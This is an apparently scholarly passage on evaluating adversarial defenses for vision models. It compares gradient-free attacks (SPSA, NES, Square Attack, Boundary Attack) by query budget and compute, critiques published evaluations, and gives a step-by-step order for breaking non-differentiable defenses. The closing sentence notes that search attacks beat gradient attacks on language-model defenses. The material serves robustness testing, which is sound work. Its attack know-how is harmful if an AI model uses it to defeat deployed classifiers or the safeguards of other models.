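NES and Bandits did less damage than PGD on every dataset, and Nafez and colleagues take this to confirm that the robustness carries over to attackers without the weights. The comparison is a weak check on PGD. NES never lowered the AUROC by more than 0.9 points, and the test includes no undefended detector to check whether NES works. The inputs are also very large, with about 15 million values in a video of 100 frames, each 224 pixels square. By the earlier estimate for equal slopes, even 8,192 random directions per step would give the right sign for only about 51% of those values.

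On UCF-Crime, PGD lowered the AUROC by 1.5 points and AutoAttack lowered it by 8.1. An evaluator who compared only NES with PGD would have seen the expected order and accepted an AUROC under attack that was more than six points too high.

AutoAttack includes Square Attack, whose separate result could have helped explain the gap. Nafez and colleagues report only the combined figure, so it is unclear whether a better gradient attack or the gradient-free one was responsible. They replaced the loss in the gradient attacks with one based on anomaly scores but left Square Attack unchanged, saying that it does not depend on the loss. However, Square Attack does need an objective, because it keeps or discards each square by comparing scores.

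### A spiking object detector

The results in *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) contain one of the warning signs, although the study did not include a query attack. Kang and Baek studied object detectors built from spiking neural networks, whose neurons send a pulse when their accumulated input crosses a threshold. The threshold has no useful derivative, so both training and PGD must use a smooth stand-in.

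Ten-step PGD at ε = 8 reduced the mean average precision of one detector, EMS-YOLO, from 0.528 to 0.042. Mean average precision is a standard measure of detection accuracy. EMS-YOLO still reported 71% as many objects as before, but nearly all of these detections were wrong. On the other detectors, the same attack mostly made the detections disappear. Kang and Baek conclude that the type of failure can depend on the kind of hardware arithmetic a model uses.

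Their attack, ten-step PGD, tries to lower the total confidence of all detections. It removed 75.4% of them at ε = 2, 72.2% at ε = 4, and only 29.0% at ε = 8. Every change allowed at ε = 2 is also allowed at ε = 8, so a well-optimised attack should remove at least 75.4% at the larger budget. Auto-PGD with 100 steps removed 89.0%. Ten-step PGD was therefore far from the best attack on its own objective, and detections may have survived as much because the attack was short as because the network was robust.

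Kang and Baek acknowledge the resemblance to obfuscated gradients but give three arguments against that explanation. Perturbations made on other detectors had almost no effect on EMS-YOLO. More PGD steps removed more detections. Adding a term that disturbs the neurons' internal state raised the loss of accuracy on EMS-YOLO from 92.0% to 94.4%, but had no measurable effect on the other spiking detectors.

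The increase with more steps is good evidence that the gradients carry some information. The failed transfer is weaker evidence, because perturbations often fail to transfer between networks that differ internally. The extra term shows that the gradients are usable, but also that ordinary PGD had not found the strongest attack.

They leave query attacks and the full AutoAttack to future work. PGD already destroys EMS-YOLO's accuracy, so showing that the model is vulnerable does not require a query attack. Square Attack on the same total confidence would test whether the wrong detections also survive an attack that does not use the stand-in gradient.

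## What the cases share and where they differ: access, cost and blind spots

All the gradient-free attacks in the earlier cases ran the complete defended model and used its outputs to choose the next input, so they did not need to know why its gradients were unusable. But each attack relies on a particular kind of output, and a defense that corrupts it can stop the attack without removing any adversarial examples. The table compares the four families of gradient-free attack and includes BPDA, which substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, as a reference. Budgets are per image.

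| Family | Output needed | Typical budget | Masking it can get past | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-difference (SPSA, NES, ZOO) | Class scores | About 10,000 queries for NES, up to 1.6 million for SPSA | Rounding, long loops and jagged losses, if the probes are wide enough | Random outputs, saturated or reshaped scores, probes that are too short |
| Evolutionary (GenAttack, CMA-ES) | Class scores | About 1,000 to 20,000 queries | Rounding, and losses with little local structure | Candidates that all score the same, very large inputs |
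| Random search (Square Attack) | Class scores | 5,000 to 20,000 queries | Rounding, discontinuities and losses with many local peaks | Random choice between models, scores that rise as the true margin falls |
| Label-only (Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, RayS) | Predicted label | 25,000 to 1.2 million queries | Anything that leaves the labels unchanged, including saturated, reshaped or hidden scores | Labels that vary between queries, rugged decision boundaries, too few queries |
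| BPDA (reference) | Weights and gradients | 100 to 1,000 gradient steps, sometimes more | Rounding, and preprocessing whose gradients vanish | An approximation that gives misleading gradients |

Evaluators gain most by combining attacks that fail for different reasons. Carlini and colleagues warn against running several nearly identical attacks. SPSA and NES are a good example, since their results on an undefended ResNet-50 never differed by more than one percentage point. Combining either one with a label-only attack is more useful than running both.

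Seeing more of a model's output does not always lead to a stronger attack in practice. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on models that outsiders can only query, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) studied services that return scores for only the few highest-ranked classes. They adapted Square Attack to this setting and beat the previous best method, but label-only attacks still did better. An attacker can always ignore the scores and run a label-only attack, so this result reflects a lack of good attacks for partial scores. An evaluator who has scores should also try an attack that ignores them.

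### Counting queries

A finite-difference attack that changes one value at a time needs two queries per value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient takes 6,144 queries. A 224-pixel-wide ImageNet image has 150,528 values and needs 301,056 queries. A hundred PGD steps using these estimates would take about 614,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 30 million on ImageNet.

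SPSA's published batch size is 8,192. If this counts random directions, as in the algorithm that Uesato and colleagues printed, each round takes 16,384 queries and the maximum of 100 rounds takes 1,638,400. If it counts evaluated images, as in CleverHans, 100 rounds take 819,200. An appendix to the paper describes the batch size as the number of finite-difference estimates, which supports the higher figure. Both totals assume all 100 rounds, but in many cases the attack finished in fewer than ten.

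At the higher count, one SPSA round on CIFAR-10 takes 2.7 times as many queries as a coordinate-by-coordinate gradient, and its estimate is noisier. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) compared SPSA with direct gradient estimation on small images and found that direct estimation worked better. On ImageNet, however, a coordinate-by-coordinate gradient takes 18 times as many queries as an SPSA round.

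SPSA may still be worth the queries it needs on small images if the defense rounds its inputs. With JPEG compression, shifting all 64 values in a block at random typically changes the amounts being rounded about eight times as much as shifting a single value by the same step, so it is more likely to push one across a rounding threshold.

These budgets are far larger than necessary for attacking undefended CIFAR-10 models. Uesato and colleagues report that SPSA, NES and ZOO each reduced a model's accuracy to 0% with fewer than 32,768 evaluations per image, and that SPSA reduced it to below 5% with 2,048.

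Label-only attacks vary even more. Brendel and colleagues counted the passes each attack made through an undefended ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images. The Boundary Attack took 1.2 million forward passes, while Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool took 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Library settings can fall well short of what an attack needs. Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* documentation gives the Boundary Attack a default of 5,000 iterations with a maximum of 25 directions. If every iteration tried all 25, the attack would test 125,000 sideways steps, about a tenth of the 1.2 million passes that Brendel and colleagues measured.

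### Compute time for 1,000 images

The next table converts these counts into time on one graphics processor (GPU) for 1,000 ImageNet images and an undefended ResNet-50. The times are based on the assumptions that the GPU classifies 2,000 images a second, a round figure and not a measurement, and that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. One PGD step then takes as long as three queries. A GPU twice as fast would halve every time in the table.

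| Attack | Passes per image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7 forward, 37 backward | 40 seconds |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 forward, 100 backward | 2.5 minutes |
| Square Attack, AutoAttack's limit | 5,000 forward | 42 minutes |
| Carlini–Wagner | 16,000 forward, 16,000 backward | 6.7 hours |
| SPSA, ten rounds | 163,840 forward | 23 hours |
| One coordinate-by-coordinate gradient | 301,056 forward | 42 hours |
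| Boundary Attack | 1.2 million forward | 6.9 days |
| SPSA, 100 rounds | 0.8 to 1.6 million forward | 4.7 to 9.5 days |

Square Attack run to AutoAttack's query limit takes about 17 times as much compute as 100 steps of PGD, and a full run of SPSA takes up to about 5,500 times as much. An evaluator can therefore add Square Attack to almost any test, but has to plan ahead to run SPSA or the Boundary Attack.

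The times assume that the GPU always has a full batch. SPSA can easily fill one by evaluating all the probes in a round together. The Boundary Attack needs each answer before it can choose the next step, so an evaluator has to attack many images in parallel to fill a batch. At 5 milliseconds per query, attacking the images one at a time would take 100 minutes per image and more than two months for 1,000 images.

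Robust models take longer to test because an attack that stops when it succeeds uses its full budget only on the images it cannot break, and robust models have more of these. In AutoAttack, Square Attack runs only on the images that survive the gradient attacks, so if 440 of the 1,000 survive, it takes at most about 18 minutes instead of 42.

### When queries matter

The number of queries limits an outsider attacking an online service. If the service charged $1 per 1,000 queries, 1.2 million queries would cost $1,200 for one image, and at ten queries a second they would take 33 hours. The operator could also notice a long series of nearly identical images. An attacker who only needs a change too small to notice can stop much earlier.

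An outsider's options also depend on their access and data. Suya and colleagues classify attackers by four properties: whether they can query the model while building the attack; whether the model returns only a label, a few scores or all of them; how closely their data matches the model's training data; and whether they have enough data to train a good substitute model. Several combinations have had little research. An attacker who cannot query the model has to rely on transfer.

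An evaluator with the weights is limited only by computation, so the number of queries is a poor basis for choosing an attack. An attack that succeeds quickly on easy images may fail on more of the hard ones. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until their success rate stops rising and comparing them by total running time instead of an arbitrary number of iterations. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Suya and colleagues also consider untargeted attacks on undefended models mostly solved, and ask for tests on robust models or with a chosen target class.

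The evaluator can also remove a layer, fix the random seed or read the logits before a defense changes them, which no number of queries would allow. Testing only through the model's public outputs gives up these advantages. That makes sense for estimating what an outsider could do, but not for measuring robustness.

### Slow defenses

An attack's running time is the number of queries multiplied by the time per query, and a defense can increase the time per query. If a defense made each classification 100 times slower, a full SPSA run on 1,000 images would take up to 2.6 years instead of 9.5 days, by the estimates above. An evaluator might then attack only 100 images and stop after ten rounds, which would still take 9.5 days. Uesato and colleagues cut their PixelDefend test to 100 images for the same reason.

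When time is short, an evaluator should use fewer images rather than weaken the attack. In the tests on an undefended ResNet-50, SPSA left 29% accuracy with 256 directions per round and 0% with 8,192. Using 256 directions, the evaluator could attack 3,200 images with the computation needed to attack 100 using 8,192. This would measure accuracy under the weaker attack to within about 2 percentage points, but the result would be 29 points above the model's true robust accuracy. Breaking all 100 images with 8,192 directions would show that the true figure is unlikely to exceed 4%.

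Randomised detectors can be just as slow. Tramèr and colleagues broke one that adds many samples of random noise to each image and checks how much the logits change. In one of its standard settings, each decision takes thousands of classifier evaluations. At 1,000 evaluations per decision, even Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image, would take 29 days for 1,000 images.

Slow and non-differentiable defenses also cause problems for their designers. Uesato and colleagues note that adversarial training would not currently be practical for a non-differentiable model, because training has to attack every batch and gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones. They call a model transparent if a computationally efficient attack can find most of its adversarial examples. If a defense is not transparent, its designers cannot easily measure its robustness.

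### Transfer starts and hybrid attacks

An evaluator can often avoid most of the queries by starting from a transfer attack. The substitute model can be the classifier without its defense, but Carlini and colleagues also suggest using an adversarially trained model or attacking several substitutes at once. They also suggest choosing examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence.

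An evaluator can save time by testing the transferred images on the defended model first, then running the query attack only on those it still classifies correctly. Against JPEG compression at ε = 2, the transfer attack left 15% accuracy, so SPSA would have had to attack only about 150 of 1,000 images. At the table's rates, a full run would take at most 1.4 days instead of 9.5. This would save much less time on PixelDefend, where the strongest transfer attack left 75% accuracy.

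Transfer can also shorten the search on each remaining image. An image that transferred from a substitute gives the Boundary Attack a starting point much closer to the original than random noise. Foolbox lets the user supply a starting image or choose another attack to create one. Attacks with a fixed budget can likewise start from a transferred image that failed to fool the target, instead of from random stripes or noise.

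Suya and colleagues show how much a substitute can help. They compared Square Attack with ODS-RGF, a more recent attack, and with a hybrid that adds substitute models to Square Attack:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with substitutes | 100% | 117 |

The hybrid needed about a twentieth of the queries of the original, which overturned ODS-RGF's apparent lead. The comparison counts only queries to the target. An evaluator would also have to train the substitutes, unless suitable models already existed, and attack them.

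A start transferred from a surrogate model can steer the search towards weaknesses that the defended model does not share, so evaluators should also try a few random starts on images that survive a hybrid attack.

### An order of work for a non-differentiable defense

The cheap attacks are often also the strongest, so an evaluator with the weights should usually leave the expensive gradient-free attacks until last:

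1. **Attack the undefended classifier.** PGD should reduce its accuracy to about 0% at the stated budget. If not, the attack code or its settings are at fault.
2. **Remove or rewrite the obstacle.** One defense that Tramèr and colleagues examined applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs. Mathematically this returns y, but it made the gradients numerically unstable. Deleting it broke the defense.
3. **Try BPDA** if the step has to stay. If the defense is random, fix the randomness first, then average over it.
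4. **Transfer** examples from the classifier without the step and record every success.
5. **Run Square Attack** on the surviving images, then a label-only attack such as RayS or HopSkipJump.
6. **Run SPSA** or another finite-difference attack on the remaining images, or on a random sample of them, with several probe sizes.

If a gradient-free attack breaks images that the gradient attack missed, the evaluator should return to step 2 or 3.

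When to stop an attack depends on its purpose. An evaluator who only wants to test a designer's claim can stop once accuracy is well below the claimed figure. Tramèr and colleagues did this rather than try to reduce every model to 0%. Someone who wants to publish a robust accuracy has to continue until more effort no longer lowers it. Doubling the iterations is one test of that, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million steps of gradient descent.

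An attack can also stop improving because it is stuck, as ZOO probably was on the boosted trees. Before ending a test, an evaluator should change the probe size, the loss and the starting points, and confirm that attacks from other families don't break more images.

### Fixed test suites and custom attacks

Researchers disagree about how far a fixed set of attacks can replace attacks tuned to each defense. Tramèr and colleagues conclude from the thirteen defenses they studied that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need such tuning. AutoAttack, however, lowered the reported accuracy of all but one of 49 models without any tuning.

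The randomised detector shows that a fixed suite of attacks can miss weaknesses in a defence. It rejects an image if adding noise changes the logits too much, on the assumption that adversarial examples are less stable than ordinary images. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The test is sensitive both to the unusually confident mistakes that PGD produces and to the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which lie so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes their label.

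Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to make the altered image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. The altered images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

A better optimiser would not have solved this problem, because the standard attacks had the wrong objective. AutoAttack's four attacks, including Square Attack, search only for a wrong label and don't account for rejection. Gradient-free attacks don't need a usable gradient, but an evaluator still has to choose the right objective. The Boundary Attack accepts any yes-or-no test of success, even a non-differentiable one. An evaluator could define success as a wrong label that the detector accepts, and start from an ordinary image of another class, though the detector's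 randomness would make the search harder.

Requiring designers to write their own attacks has not solved the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of defense papers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Almost all of the thirteen defenses had been tested this way, and all thirteen still failed. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The necessary techniques already existed, and Tramèr and colleagues describe the problem as methodological.

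Custom attacks also take a lot of expert time. Carlini and colleagues report that the team that examined the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long re-implementing them as testing them. They also estimate that only one paper re-evaluates earlier defenses for every ten that propose new ones. A fixed suite of attacks can at least test every new model in the same way.

A suite is therefore enough to reject a defense, because anyone can verify the adversarial examples it finds, but it can't by itself establish that a defense is robust, particularly if the defense is random, non-differentiable or able to reject inputs. RobustBench excludes most such models. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors re-evaluated defenses for language models and found that search attacks generally worked better against them than gradient attacks, which are less reliable on text.
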